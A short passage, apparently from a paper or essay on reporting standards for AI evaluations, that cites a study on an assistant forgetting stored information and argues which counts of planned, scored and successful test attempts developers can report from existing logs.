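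Small teams can report the basics. In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, a single-author paper on deleting information from an assistant's memory, Ramesh (2026) lists the unit and denominator for each of seven studies in one table and warns readers not to pool them.

A laboratory already has the data for the counts in the minimum template, but other parts can require new experiments, such as measuring an attack against a model known to be dangerous or testing reworded versions of every prompt. Kaur's claim that the template needs no new data is therefore too optimistic. A developer with little time should start with the numbers of planned, scored and successful attempts for each kind of test, which its logs should already contain.
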